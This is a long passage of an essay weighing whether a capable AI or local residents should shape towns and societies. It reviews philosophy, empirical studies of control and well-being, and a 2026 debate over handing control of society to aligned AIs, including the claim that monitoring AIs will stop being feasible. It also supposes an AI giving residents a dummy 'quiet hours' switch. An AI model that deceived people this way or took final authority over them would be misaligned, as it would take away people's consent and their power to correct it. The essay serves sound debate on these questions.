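This is correct, and it removes a large part of the argument. A polluted well is bad for people whatever culture they grew up in. But there can be many ways to meet a fixed need. Central Asian herders, for instance, probably cope with the body's limited ability to digest lactose by making foods such as yogurt. Similarly, many different river towns could keep people equally healthy, but within a few years the residents of each would have different skills, tastes and friendships.

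It is harder to get from there to human control, because the town partly shapes the tastes that residents bring to a town meeting. The argument needs a moral premise to favour the residents, such as that when the evidence doesn't settle what sort of people a town should raise, those who will live there have a better claim to decide than an outsider.

The premise is plausible. We let parents choose a child's first language, even though the child can't consent and a linguist might choose one with better prospects. But most societies limit what parents may do, and a town that kept its children awake every night for the sake of a market would be close to a similar limit.

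### Many attempts instead of one

Mill also had a practical reason for leaving people free to live differently. Because people are fallible, he thought it useful to have "different experiments of living", as long as they don't harm anyone else. If many groups try different things independently, some will find arrangements that work, others can copy them, and the failures will mostly stay local.

Suppose twenty towns each choose a plan independently, and each plan has a one in ten chance of being excellent. The chance that at least one town finds an excellent plan is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the other towns can then copy it. If all twenty adopt the same plan, the chance is 10%. If instead each plan has a one in ten chance of a hidden flaw that ruins the town, two towns fail on average under either policy. But with a single plan, there is a one in ten chance that all twenty fail together,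 leaving no healthy town to learn from or move to.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats science and the market economy as large examples of this kind of learning. No agency decides which scientific claims are accepted, and no planner sets most prices. The paper uses this point to argue against nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, doubts that arrangements nobody designed deserve special trust, since they steer people too. The paper defends such arrangements on the grounds that they adjust as many separate people make choices and respond to what happens.

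That works only if people can tell success from failure, and often they can't. A levee, like badly processed manioc, can look like a success for years. Real towns also copy one another's mistakes.

An AI could do better on both counts. It could simulate thousands of towns before anyone built one, then run real trials with comparison towns and careful records, and stop the bad ones early. Human history has almost nothing as informative, and many of its experiments ruined people who never agreed to take part.

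Simulations will help most with levees and pipes, whose behaviour depends on physics and fairly predictable habits. They will help less with the market street, which depends on wants and friendships that people will form only by living there. Real trials avoid that problem, but somebody has to decide what counts as success. The people in Mill's experiments judge the results for themselves, and they can disagree with each other or give up. If one AI designs all the trials and scores them on one measure, a flaw in that measure will affect the verdict on every town, however much the towns differ.

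Policy B can lose the same protection. Acemoglu (2023) worries that a large share of humanity might get its information from a single AI model. If all twenty towns voted freely after asking the same model for advice, they could end up with nearly the same plan, so independent attempts require different sources of advice as well as separate votes.

Separate attempts also help little when the damage crosses borders or nobody can undo it. Twenty towns can each experiment with their own streets, but what one town does to a shared river or the climate affects the others.

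### Keeping what already exists

All four arguments concern who should make changes, or how. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a reason to make fewer changes. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Political conservatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, accuse their rivals of exaggerating the power of theoretical reason. That complaint loses some of its force if an AI reasons far better than any previous planner, but Cohen's argument does not rely on it.

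His reason is that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, as well as for the amount of value it contains. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. On Cohen's view, that person treated the statue as a mere container for beauty. An AI that moved the market to a slightly better hall would make the same mistake. The bias doesn't protect the polluted well, because the pollution has no value to keep.

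Nebel objects to Cohen's principle because we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, although it is valuable while it lasts. The principle also protects whatever happens to exist now. If a college changes its character completely but remains somewhat valuable, the principle gives us reason to keep the new college but none to restore the old one. Similarly, if the AI had moved the market last year, the principle would now protect the hall.

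Nebel also discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's version, in which our reason to preserve a valuable thing depends on our valuing it. Valuing something in this sense requires being acquainted with it, so nobody can yet value a replacement that doesn't exist. This version fits the river town better, because it gives the residents a reason to keep the market that an outsider may lack. A forecast that they will come to love the hall doesn't cancel that reason.

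*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by how much good they bring about, can count a thing's history as part of its value. This lets them account for many of these cases. If the market scores 10 for what it does and 3 for its history, a hall should replace it if the hall scores 14 but not if it scores 12. Other reasons can also outweigh Cohen's bias, as Nebel states it, so the two views may often recommend the same thing. They differ most over small gains, which Cohen would usually turn down.

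Cohen's argument applies to people as well as to AI, since residents can vote to demolish a market they would later miss. It favours human control only indirectly, because the people attached to a place are the ones who know what they would give up.

### Who did the shaping before?

Most people in that history did not take part in shaping their surroundings. Landowners enclosed fields, kings laid out capitals, and everyone grew up among things that earlier generations had built. In the 1880s, workers in George Pullman's company town near Chicago could rent their houses from their employer but never buy them. Brasília was a government project, and its finished plan had no place for the labourers who built it. A defender of policy A can fairly ask what people would lose if an AI took over decisions that most of them never made.

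This objection seriously weakens the appeal to history. If a good life requires shaping one's surroundings, most people in the past had little chance to do so, and their example gives no reason to keep things as they were. The objection also weakens the claim that history was a series of free experiments, since an empire could impose one plan on many towns. It does less damage to the argument from stored knowledge, because a tenant with no say over the land may still know where it floods.

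Yet people who didn't choose their surroundings often changed them. Brasília's labourers occupied land and pressed the government until it recognized their settlements. The plan had shops in the housing districts face the lawns, with the road behind them for deliveries, but shopkeepers put their entrances on the road side, which gave the districts something like an ordinary street. Rulers also needed farmers and builders, who could work slowly, leave or revolt. An AI whose machines did all the work would need none of them, so residents would need another source of influence, such as a legal right to refuse.

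The better case for human control is therefore about the future. Anyone who makes it is arguing that people should have more control over their environments than most have had, and has to show that people would gain from it.

### What changes as an AI learns more

The argument from stored knowledge weakens most as an AI learns more, because it depends on the planner being ignorant. With enough observation and conversation, an AI could learn most of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know, apart from wants that have not formed yet. The argument from experiment weakens too, since a better planner needs fewer trials and makes fewer mistakes. But it still applies to some degree as long as the AI can be wrong, because a mistake is much harder to notice and escape when every town shares it.

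Better knowledge hardly affects the argument from co-adaptation. Even if an AI could forecast exactly how living on each street would shape people, the town would still have to decide what sort of people it wanted to raise. The value of taking part and Cohen's bias towards existing things don't depend on how much the planner knows either. But people weigh the values behind these reasons differently, and none of the reasons is strong enough to justify leaving a well polluted.

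## Do people do better in surroundings they control?

People could gain from having more say over their surroundings in three ways. They might make better decisions than an outsider would. They might be happier with a decision because they made it themselves, even if an outsider would have chosen the same thing. Or they might value deciding for its own sake and accept a worse result to keep that power. For example, if the river town's residents choose the site for a footbridge, they may pick one that more people will use, they may like the site more because they picked it, or they may simply want the choice to be theirs. Most studies can detect only one of these effects.

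### Plants in a nursing home

The best-known experiment took place in 1973 at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and they reported their test of the idea in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. She told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms, and she offered each of them a plant to look after. She told second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them and had tried to make their rooms pleasant. These residents also got plants, which the nurses watered. The two talks resembled small-scale versions of policy B and policy A, respectively.

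Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents had improved more than the others in alertness, active participation and general well-being. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives the staff's ratings of residents' happiness, which rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. Almost a third of the difference therefore came from the decline on the second floor, where residents had been told that staff would take care of everything. The ratings cover only 45 residents, about half of those in the study.

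Langer and Rodin chose two floors with similar residents and decided at random which floor would hear which talk, so any other difference between the floors could have caused the result. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, suggests that the upper floor, which was given more choice, may have had kinder staff, more sunshine or fitter residents. With only one floor in each group, no statistical test can rule these explanations out.

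Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and found that 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor. They reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference, which means that chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 500 tries. The finding made the study famous, but they had miscalculated the score. In a published correction, they lowered it to 1.73 and asked for "a more cautious interpretation". The psychologist Green (2014) gives the corrected figure as 1.74, which means that chance would produce such a difference about 8% of the time. Hall counted more than 900 citations of the original and perhaps three of the correction.

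The study had too few residents to show whether the talk affected mortality, although Hall concludes that it had no effect. The death rates were 15% and 30%, which would be an enormous benefit if it were real, but the data are compatible with anything from two extra deaths per hundred people to about 32 fewer. Later tests have also been too small to settle the question. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, which used much the same method, had 14 residents in each group.

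The more modest claim that having choices improves motivation has better support. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies and found a small to moderate benefit on average. Many of those studies offered trivial choices, such as which puzzle to work on, so they provide little evidence about the effects of living for years in a place one has shaped.

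### Giving control and taking it back

For *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), the psychologist Richard Schulz randomly divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups over about two months. Residents in the first group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Those in the second couldn't choose but knew in advance when a student would come. Students dropped in on the third group unannounced, and the fourth had no visits. Schulz matched the visits so that the first three groups saw students about equally often.

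The residents who controlled their visits did better on health, mood and activity than those whose visitors came unannounced. But residents who only knew the schedule did just as well as those who set it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that control helps beyond making visits predictable, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

Schulz and Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the programme ended, in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978). The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed about level. Loss of company cannot easily explain the decline, because the third group also lost its visitors and did not decline. Residents in the first two groups may have come to rely on being able to arrange or predict visits, and so felt the loss more.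 Each group also started with ten people, so a few illnesses could have produced much of the pattern.

Suppose an AI lets the river town's residents run the market street for a year, then takes back control because it now predicts it could do better. If Schulz's results hold more widely, the residents could lose whatever they had gained and perhaps more. The AI would have to consider that risk before starting the trial. It might reasonably decide not to offer control if it expected to take it back, and if it had already offered control, it would have a reason to leave it in place. The results also suggest that telling residents early and reliably what will change may give them much of the benefit of control.

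Two office experiments in Knight and Haslam's *The Relative Merits of Lean, Enriched, and Empowered Offices* (2010) tested the withdrawal of control more directly. In the first, Knight and Haslam randomly assigned 112 people to four versions of a small, windowless office. One group worked in a bare room, and another worked among six plants and six pictures that the experimenter had arranged. A third group arranged the plants and pictures themselves, using as many as they liked. The fourth group did the same, but the experimenter then rearranged everything. Participants sorted playing cards, crossed out every letter "b" in a magazine article, and rated the experience from 1 to 7. Knight and Haslam then repeated the experiment with 47 office workers in a London office, using company memos instead of cards.

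| | Bare room | Experimenter decorated | Worker decorated | Worker overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the room (first experiment) | 3.32 | 5.39 | 5.49 | 4.57 |
| Psychological comfort (first experiment) | 4.01 | 4.74 | 5.72 | 4.24 |
| Minutes to finish both tasks (first experiment) | 22.8 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 20.5 |
| Psychological comfort (second experiment) | 3.02 | 4.98 | 5.68 | 3.20 |
| Job satisfaction (second experiment) | 3.51 | 5.06 | 5.25 | 4.02 |

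In the first experiment, people who decorated the room themselves rated it no higher than did people who found it already decorated. Yet they felt more comfortable in it and finished the tasks about 15% faster, without making more mistakes. They seem to have been more satisfied with much the same room. People whose choices the experimenter overruled rated the room lower and felt less physically comfortable, although the air conditioning kept it at 21 °C for everyone.

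The benefit of decorating the room oneself was less certain among the office workers. Those who decorated did the letter task faster than people in the ready-decorated office, but they were no more satisfied with the work, and the difference in psychological comfort could be due to chance. The harm from being overruled was much clearer. Workers who were overruled felt barely more comfortable than people in the bare office, despite having plants and pictures around them.

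These experiments lasted a single session, and Knight ran the first one himself, knowing which group each person was in. A plant-hire business and a furniture maker helped to fund the research, though they had more to gain from showing that decorated offices beat bare ones than from showing that control helps. Undoing somebody's work without a good reason is also rude, and participants who challenged the experimenter were told only that their design did not meet the experiment's requirements. An AI that explained beforehand which decisions it might reverse, and why, could do less harm.

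*Effect of sense of control on emotional experience and response* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a laboratory experiment with 55 Chinese students. Positive mood fell from 2.93 to 2.70 among students who were made to feel less in control during a task. It rose slightly among the others, but that rise could be due to chance. This is weak support for the idea that losing control hurts more than having it helps, because the change was small and the students lost control only of a laboratory task.

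Feeling in control may be enough to produce some of these benefits. Perlmuter and Monty argue in *Control*, based on experiments with people and animals, that the illusion of control significantly improves performance. In *Urban Stress* (1972), the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer describe experiments in which people worked through bursts of loud noise. Some had a button they believed would stop the noise. Most never pressed it, yet they later persisted longer at difficult puzzles and made fewer proofreading errors than people who had heard the same noise without a button.

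This is a problem for anyone who defends human control by citing its effects on mood or health. An AI that optimized those outcomes could give each household above the market a switch labelled "quiet hours" that does nothing. If the residents never found out, the switch might help them about as much as a real one. Most people would still object, but they would need a reason other than the measured effects on mood or health.

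### What people pay to decide

To test whether people value control for its own sake, an experiment has to separate that value from the value of the better results they expect control to bring. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to do this using a game between a principal and an agent. Whoever holds the decision chooses a project and how much effort to put into it. Effort costs money but makes success more likely. The principal can keep the decision or hand it to the agent, and she states the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand it over. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

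The researchers then turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and payments but nothing to decide, and measured how much money each lottery was worth to the principal. If she cared only about money and risk, she should value the two equally. Most principals valued the delegation lottery more, by about 17% on average. They had therefore required better odds before letting somebody else decide, and the difference in value between the lotteries shows how much making the decision themselves was worth to them.

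Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a simpler game in *The Control Premium*. Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately estimated their own and their partner's chances of being right. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Because this comparison uses participants' own estimates, overconfidence cannot explain the result unless they hid it when giving those estimates.

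These two experiments can show whether people value control for its own sake, but not whether control improves their decisions or their lives. Both were short and used small sums. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* repeated the method of Bartling and colleagues in France and Japan and again found that people valued the right to decide. Somewhat surprisingly, neither a wish for power over the other player nor one for independence from that player explained this.

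Groups behave less consistently. In the same kind of game, teams that agree easily place little or no extra value on keeping control of the decision, while teams that quarrel value it enough to distort their choices. If towns resemble those teams, residents might be most reluctant to let anyone else decide about the market when they cannot agree on it themselves.

### Canals, wells and village votes

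Shared control of real surroundings is hard to study, but one of the richest sources of evidence is Nepal, where farmers built and still run many irrigation systems and a government agency runs others. Political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues gathered records on more than a hundred of these systems. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), Ostrom and Gardner report that farmer-managed systems produced about six tonnes of crops per hectare a year, compared with about five for agency-managed ones. The farmers' systems were also better at getting water to fields at the far end of the canal, although the agency's systems generally had more modern engineering.

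The engineering may have been part of the problem. Farmers near the source can take the water first, so those at the far end depend on their restraint. In a traditional system, the barrier that diverts the river is made of stones and branches, and floods damage it every year. The farmers near the source need help to rebuild it, which gives those at the far end some bargaining power. A permanent concrete barrier removes that need. An AI whose machines maintained the canal could also weaken the farmers at the far end, even if it left every decision about water to a village meeting.

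This comparison bears on whether local people make better decisions, but nobody assigned canals to farmers or agencies at random. Agency-run canals tend to be larger and on different terrain, and the worst farmer-run canals may have failed before anyone recorded them. *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (Lam 1998) found that the farmers' advantage remained after adjusting for several such differences. Size and terrain are therefore less likely explanations, though villages that can run a canal may also be better at farming.

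Local control seems to help more with some decisions than with others. In *Is Increasing Community Participation Always a Good Thing?* (2004), Khwaja compared small infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan. Projects did better when residents took part in non-technical decisions, such as which project to build, but worse when they took part in technical ones, such as its design. Although control was again not assigned at random, the pattern fits the idea that residents know what they need but lack an engineer's knowledge of how to build it.

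*How Does Delegating Decisions to Communities Affect the Provision and Use of a Public Service?* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2021) reports a field experiment in Bangladesh that comes closer to comparing policies A and B. Many wells there contain arsenic, and a programme offered villages safe ones. The experiment randomly varied who made the decisions. In some villages, project staff decided after collecting information, and in others the community decided however it liked. In a third set, the community had to agree unanimously at a meeting that included women and poor residents. Access to safe water improved most in the third set. Villages that decided without those rules did no better than villages where staff decided, probably because influential families could put the wells where it suited them.

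For the river town's polluted well, this suggests that local knowledge improves the result if the people who have it can influence the decision. But the staff were ordinary aid workers, and a planner who knew more about where everyone walked for water might have done as well as the best villages.

Other studies compare how people who already have local control make decisions. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing projects such as roads and wells. Some randomly chosen villages held a vote open to all adults, while the rest used the customary meeting of representatives. The two groups chose similar projects, although some evidence suggested that voting moved the women's projects to poorer areas. Yet villagers who voted were much more satisfied, knew more about the projects and expected more benefit from them.

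Because the projects changed so little, most of the extra satisfaction must have come from the way the villages decided. Olken's experiment is therefore one of the clearest demonstrations of the second effect, greater satisfaction with much the same decision. It doesn't show what villagers would think of an outside planner, since both groups chose their own projects. The results also come mainly from what villagers told interviewers, and people who have just voted may feel they ought to approve.

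In a larger trial, reported in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) randomly assigned 250 Afghan villages to choose projects by secret ballot or at meetings that village leaders called. Villagers were again more satisfied after a ballot. But the leaders' preferences affected only the projects chosen at meetings, so villagers may have been more satisfied partly because the projects chosen by ballot suited more people. The trial therefore supports Olken's finding, but it separates the effect of how villagers chose from the effect of what they chose less cleanly than his did.

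People can also benefit from deciding together about something as ordinary as wallpaper. *In home or at home?* (Knight, Haslam and Haslam, 2010) followed elderly people in south-west England as they moved into a new care home. On one floor, 27 residents helped to decide how to decorate it, while those on another floor did not. Four months after the move, the first floor's residents reported better well-being, felt closer to staff and neighbours, and used the shared rooms more. Staff also thought they were happier and healthier. As in the Connecticut study, the two floors may have differed in other ways that explain the results. But planning together may have helped residents get to know each other, a benefit that an AI choosing better wallpaper would not have provided.

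### Does practice make people better at it?

Supporters of local control often hope that people who make decisions together will become better at governing themselves. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) tested this in *Reshaping Institutions*. A programme in Sierra Leone gave villages grants of about $5,000 and months of help planning how to use them, and required them to include women and young people. The researchers randomly chose 118 villages to take part and compared them with 118 that did not. Before analysing the results, they published a list of the outcomes they would examine, so they could not pick out favourable ones afterwards.

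The researchers also watched how villages handled new decisions after the programme ended. They offered each village a choice between salt and batteries and recorded who took part in choosing. They gave out vouchers that paid part of the cost of building materials and checked whether the village raised the rest, and they left a tarpaulin to see whether the community would share it. Villages in the programme had better facilities and more trade. But they were no better at acting together, and their women and young people had no more influence than those in other villages.

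The comparison villages received no grant, so the trial cannot show whether residents spent the money better than a planner would have. It can show whether several years of organized participation changed how a village governed itself, and there was no such change in the first few years. In *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023), Casey, Glennerster and colleagues studied the villages again 11 years after the programme began. They found that the gains in facilities and trade had lasted and that local institutions had improved modestly. Such changes may take a decade to appear, or they may result from the extra trade.

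Similar programmes elsewhere have mostly had the same result. White, Menon and Waddington (2018), in *Community-Driven Development*, reviewed evaluations of 23 programmes in 21 countries. The programmes built a good deal of useful infrastructure, but on average they had little or no effect on social cohesion or local government. An AI could not expect to make residents better at running their town by giving them a budget and organising a series of meetings.

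### When the planner is far better

None of these studies compares people with a planner far more capable than they are. The farmers in Nepal outperformed an ordinary irrigation agency, and the villages in Bangladesh outperformed aid workers who had limited time to learn about each place. A capable AI might well make better decisions than the farmers and villagers, so the evidence that local people decide better is the hardest to apply to such an AI.

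People may be more satisfied with a decision they made themselves than with the same decision made by a planner, however able the planner is. Office workers might resent an excellent designer who rearranged their plants almost as much as they resented Knight. But people gladly accept some expert decisions, such as a surgeon's, and an AI with a long record of good results might earn the same trust. Nobody in these experiments had years of experience with a planner that was nearly always right.

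The betting game gives a rough estimate of when people would give up control that they value in itself. If someone expects to answer half the questions correctly and will give up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings to bet on herself, she will switch to betting on her partner once the partner's chance of being right passes about 54% to 59%. With a partner who is right 95% of the time, betting on herself would cost her 47% of what she could expect to earn, so she would bet on the partner, and the average participant probably would too.

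That calculation depends on people giving up the same percentage to keep control of any decision. The percentage may be much higher for a home than for a quiz question. People who would let a better-informed partner win them a few dollars might still refuse to let that partner move their market, and none of these experiments measured what they would give up to keep that decision.

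## What is the case for letting a powerful AI arrange human surroundings?

The case for policy A is about a planner far more able than an irrigation agency or an aid worker. It rests on four premises:

1. What matters most is how well people's lives turn out.
2. A capable enough AI would arrange people's surroundings so that their lives turned out better than if they did the arranging themselves.
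3. A large enough improvement can outweigh the value of agency.
4. People can verify that the AI is really aiming at their good.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has a reason to let the AI arrange people's surroundings wherever the improvement would be large. They can accept the claims without thinking that people are stupid or don't care about having a say. People who want a say also care about other things, such as whether their children survive.

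### Clean water

Clean water is the best evidence for the second premise. In the early twentieth century, engineers began to filter and chlorinate the water that many American cities drew from rivers and lakes polluted with sewage. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), Cutler and Miller compared death rates before and after treatment in 13 cities that adopted it in different years. They estimated that clean water caused nearly half of the fall in these cities' total mortality between 1900 and 1936, and about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

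That estimate now looks much too high. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, studied 25 cities up to 1940 and corrected copying errors in the earlier figures for infant deaths. They found that filtration reduced infant mortality by roughly a tenth, and that neither filtration nor chlorination contributed much to the fall in total mortality. Death rates were also falling for several other reasons, so it is hard to say how much any one cause contributed.

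Other evidence still shows that clean water saves many lives. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Kremer, Luby and colleagues, 2023) combines 15 randomized trials from poorer countries and estimates that treating water reduces a young child's odds of dying by about a quarter. Many of those trials gave households chlorine or filters, so some of the benefit doesn't require a central planner.

Some improvements to people's surroundings need coordination, because no household can clean up a river alone. Suppose a river town has 2,000 households whose cesspits leak into the ground above the well. Fixing a pit costs $300 a year, and each fixed pit saves every household 50 cents a year in illness. A household that acts alone pays $300 and gets back 50 cents, so nobody acts. If all of them act, each pays $300 and gains $1,000. Towns can face the same problem when one town's sewage flows into the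 next town's water. Around Boston, the state responded by creating shared water and sewerage districts. Alsan and Goldin (2019), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, estimate that clean water and sewers together account for about a third of the fall in deaths among young children there between 1880 and 1920.

In all these cities, though, engineers chose the filters and pipes, while elected governments decided whether to have them. That is close to policy B with good engineers. The history therefore supports letting a more capable planner choose the means to a goal people already have, but it is much weaker evidence for letting the planner choose the goal. A defender of policy A can fairly reply that elected governments were slow, that children died in each year a city spent arguing about a filtration plant, and that an AI with the authority to build the plant at once would have saved them.

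*AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even artificial general intelligence does not offer a truly "post-human bureaucracy". Farrell and Shalizi may be underestimating how much of an official's work an AI can do. Recent major AI breakthroughs in mathematics have persuaded many people in the industry that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is close. But nobody can test a town plan the way a proof checker tests a proof, and a planner can be reliably better than the residents only if there is a fact about what counts as better.

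### Overruling people for their own good

The philosopher Sarah Conly gives a well-developed defence of the third premise in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She starts from the goals people already have. Most smokers want a long and healthy life, but they discount the distant future and expect to be luckier than average, so they choose badly by their own standards. Conly concludes that a government should sometimes take the choice away, for example by banning cigarettes. She thinks nudges are too weak, because they leave cigarettes on sale to the people who most need protection.

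Conly accepts such a law only if it helps people reach their own ends, works, has benefits that exceed its costs, and does the job more efficiently than the alternatives. Even Mill, who opposed most paternalism, accepted something like the first condition. He thought an official could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn him, because the man "does not desire to fall into the river."

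It can be hard to tell whether people have misjudged how to get what they want or simply want something else. In *Spring Cleaning* (2011), Kremer, Leino and colleagues describe an experiment in rural Kenya that protected randomly chosen springs from contamination. Diarrhoea among children fell by about a quarter. The researchers estimated the value families placed on the cleaner water from how much farther they would walk to reach a protected spring. It came to at most about $3 a year per household, far less than health planners usually assume. Perhaps the families didn't realize how much illness the water caused, in which case Conly's argument applies. But they were very poor, and may have had more urgent uses for their time and money. In that case, a planner who overruled them would be replacing their priorities with its own.

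Conly's defence supports a ban on drinking from the town's well, because everybody in the town wants to avoid poisoning and a ban would help them do so. It justifies giving the AI much less authority over the market street. Some residents want a lively street and others want quiet, and neither group is mistaken about how to get what it wants.

Conly is also writing about laws that voters can repeal. If a ban on cigarettes turns out badly, the next government can lift it. The third premise is only that a large improvement can outweigh agency, and most people who wear seat belts would agree. It doesn't follow that even a very large improvement could justify giving up the power to change one's mind later.

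### From a town to a society

In the autumn of 2026, a public dispute began over whether to apply this argument to society as a whole. That October, the essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea of handing control to AIs in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates "handoverism" from "successionism", the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think those interests may be best served by giving control to aligned AIs, meaning AIs whose aims match what people want.

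A supporter of handing power to an AI might compare government to a service that machines could take over. Most citizens already rely on officials to keep their water and bridges safe, and judge them mainly by results. If a machine gets better results, replacing the officials seems no stranger than replacing a switchboard operator. The comparison fits much of what governments do, such as issuing passports and collecting rubbish, but it fits less well when a government decides what its services are for. People who dislike an automated bank can also switch to another, whereas they may have no alternative to a government run by AI.

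Parekh lists Alexander's five proposals in order: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest how they differ. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed several elected governments, so a Kemalist AI would presumably leave politics to people and step in only to protect the basic rules. The next two names suggest AI replacing a president (Claude is the AI model made by the company Anthropic) and a legislature. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.

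The fifth proposal applies policy A on the largest possible scale, and Alexander states it most plainly. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit" (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*).

The order from weakest to strongest combines how much an AI decides with whether people can remove it, but the two can vary independently. A president with broad powers who faces an election in four years may pose less risk than a watchman with narrow powers whom nobody can dismiss.

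### Consent

Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects that even a successful handover would leave people living comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it. Her objection challenges the first premise, because if self-determination matters in itself, a comfortable life doesn't make up for losing it.

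In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them. An expert who claims that right still has to answer the question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor who knows which operation a patient needs still has to get the patient's consent.

An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, defends handing decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral philosophy. It argues that such AIs would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. It answers the worry about taking decisions away from humans by arguing that far more beings might have no voice without a handoff, because the future could contain enormous numbers of digital minds with no political rights.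 That reply matters only to someone who thinks such minds are likely to exist and to have interests, and giving them rights wouldn't require humans to give up theirs.

Even if 60% of people voted for a handover, that might not answer the objection about consent. People accept majority decisions in a democracy partly because they can try again at the next election. A handover would take away the next election, including from people who weren't yet born when the vote took place. At present, the public would probably vote against a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes the idea as extremely unpopular.

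Zhou's central argument in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) is that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. He argues that an authority that permanently ended this competition would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, and says that he does not consent to it himself.

He also argues that perfect alignment is impossible, since no complex mind is perfectly aligned even with itself. That may be true, but the case for policy A needs only an AI that is aligned well enough to do better than people would. Parents have conflicting wishes too, and many raise children well. His point about permanent losers is stronger, because it would still apply to an AI that meant well. If the river town's residents decide to keep the market, those who wanted quiet can bring it up again next year, but if an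 AI with final authority moves it, the stallholders can only hope that the AI reconsiders.

### Is there another option?

Many people who expect a handover don't want one. Teslo quotes someone who builds AI at a large laboratory as saying that a handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. He still thought it much better than everyone dying. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of this view. Her estimate is a rough impression from conversations during a few weeks in San Francisco.

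Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this attitude a "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture in October, he argued that it rests on a shared feeling that a handover is inevitable, though not everyone who expects the handover thinks it would be good. He adapted the lecture the next month as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in which he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI. Ball detests the idea and thinks its supporters have been wrong about the pace. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* that, in his view, anyone who shared the consensus five or ten years ago and heard what today's AI can do would have expected far more unemployment than there is.

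Employment figures are weak evidence about what happens once AI is much better than people at running organizations. Ball admitted this, saying that if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by humans, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go. Still, he is right that the claim that a handover is inevitable differs in kind from the four premises. It gives nobody a reason to want a handover, and if enough people believe it, they may stop looking for ways to avoid one.

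Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative he has seen to handing control to AI is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The one exception is not building superintelligent AI at all. He is not enthusiastic about a handover himself, but he criticizes AI companies for rejecting it in public without a plan to prevent it.

One of Mowshowitz's examples is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by monitoring AIs closely, and to keep aligned AIs far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organizations tend to hand over more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their aims, because the ones that do are the ones that succeed.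 A town that insisted on making its own decisions might lose its businesses to a town that let AI make them.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also argues that it will become less and less competitive to avoid deferring to AIs, and that controlling them will stop being feasible once they are capable enough.

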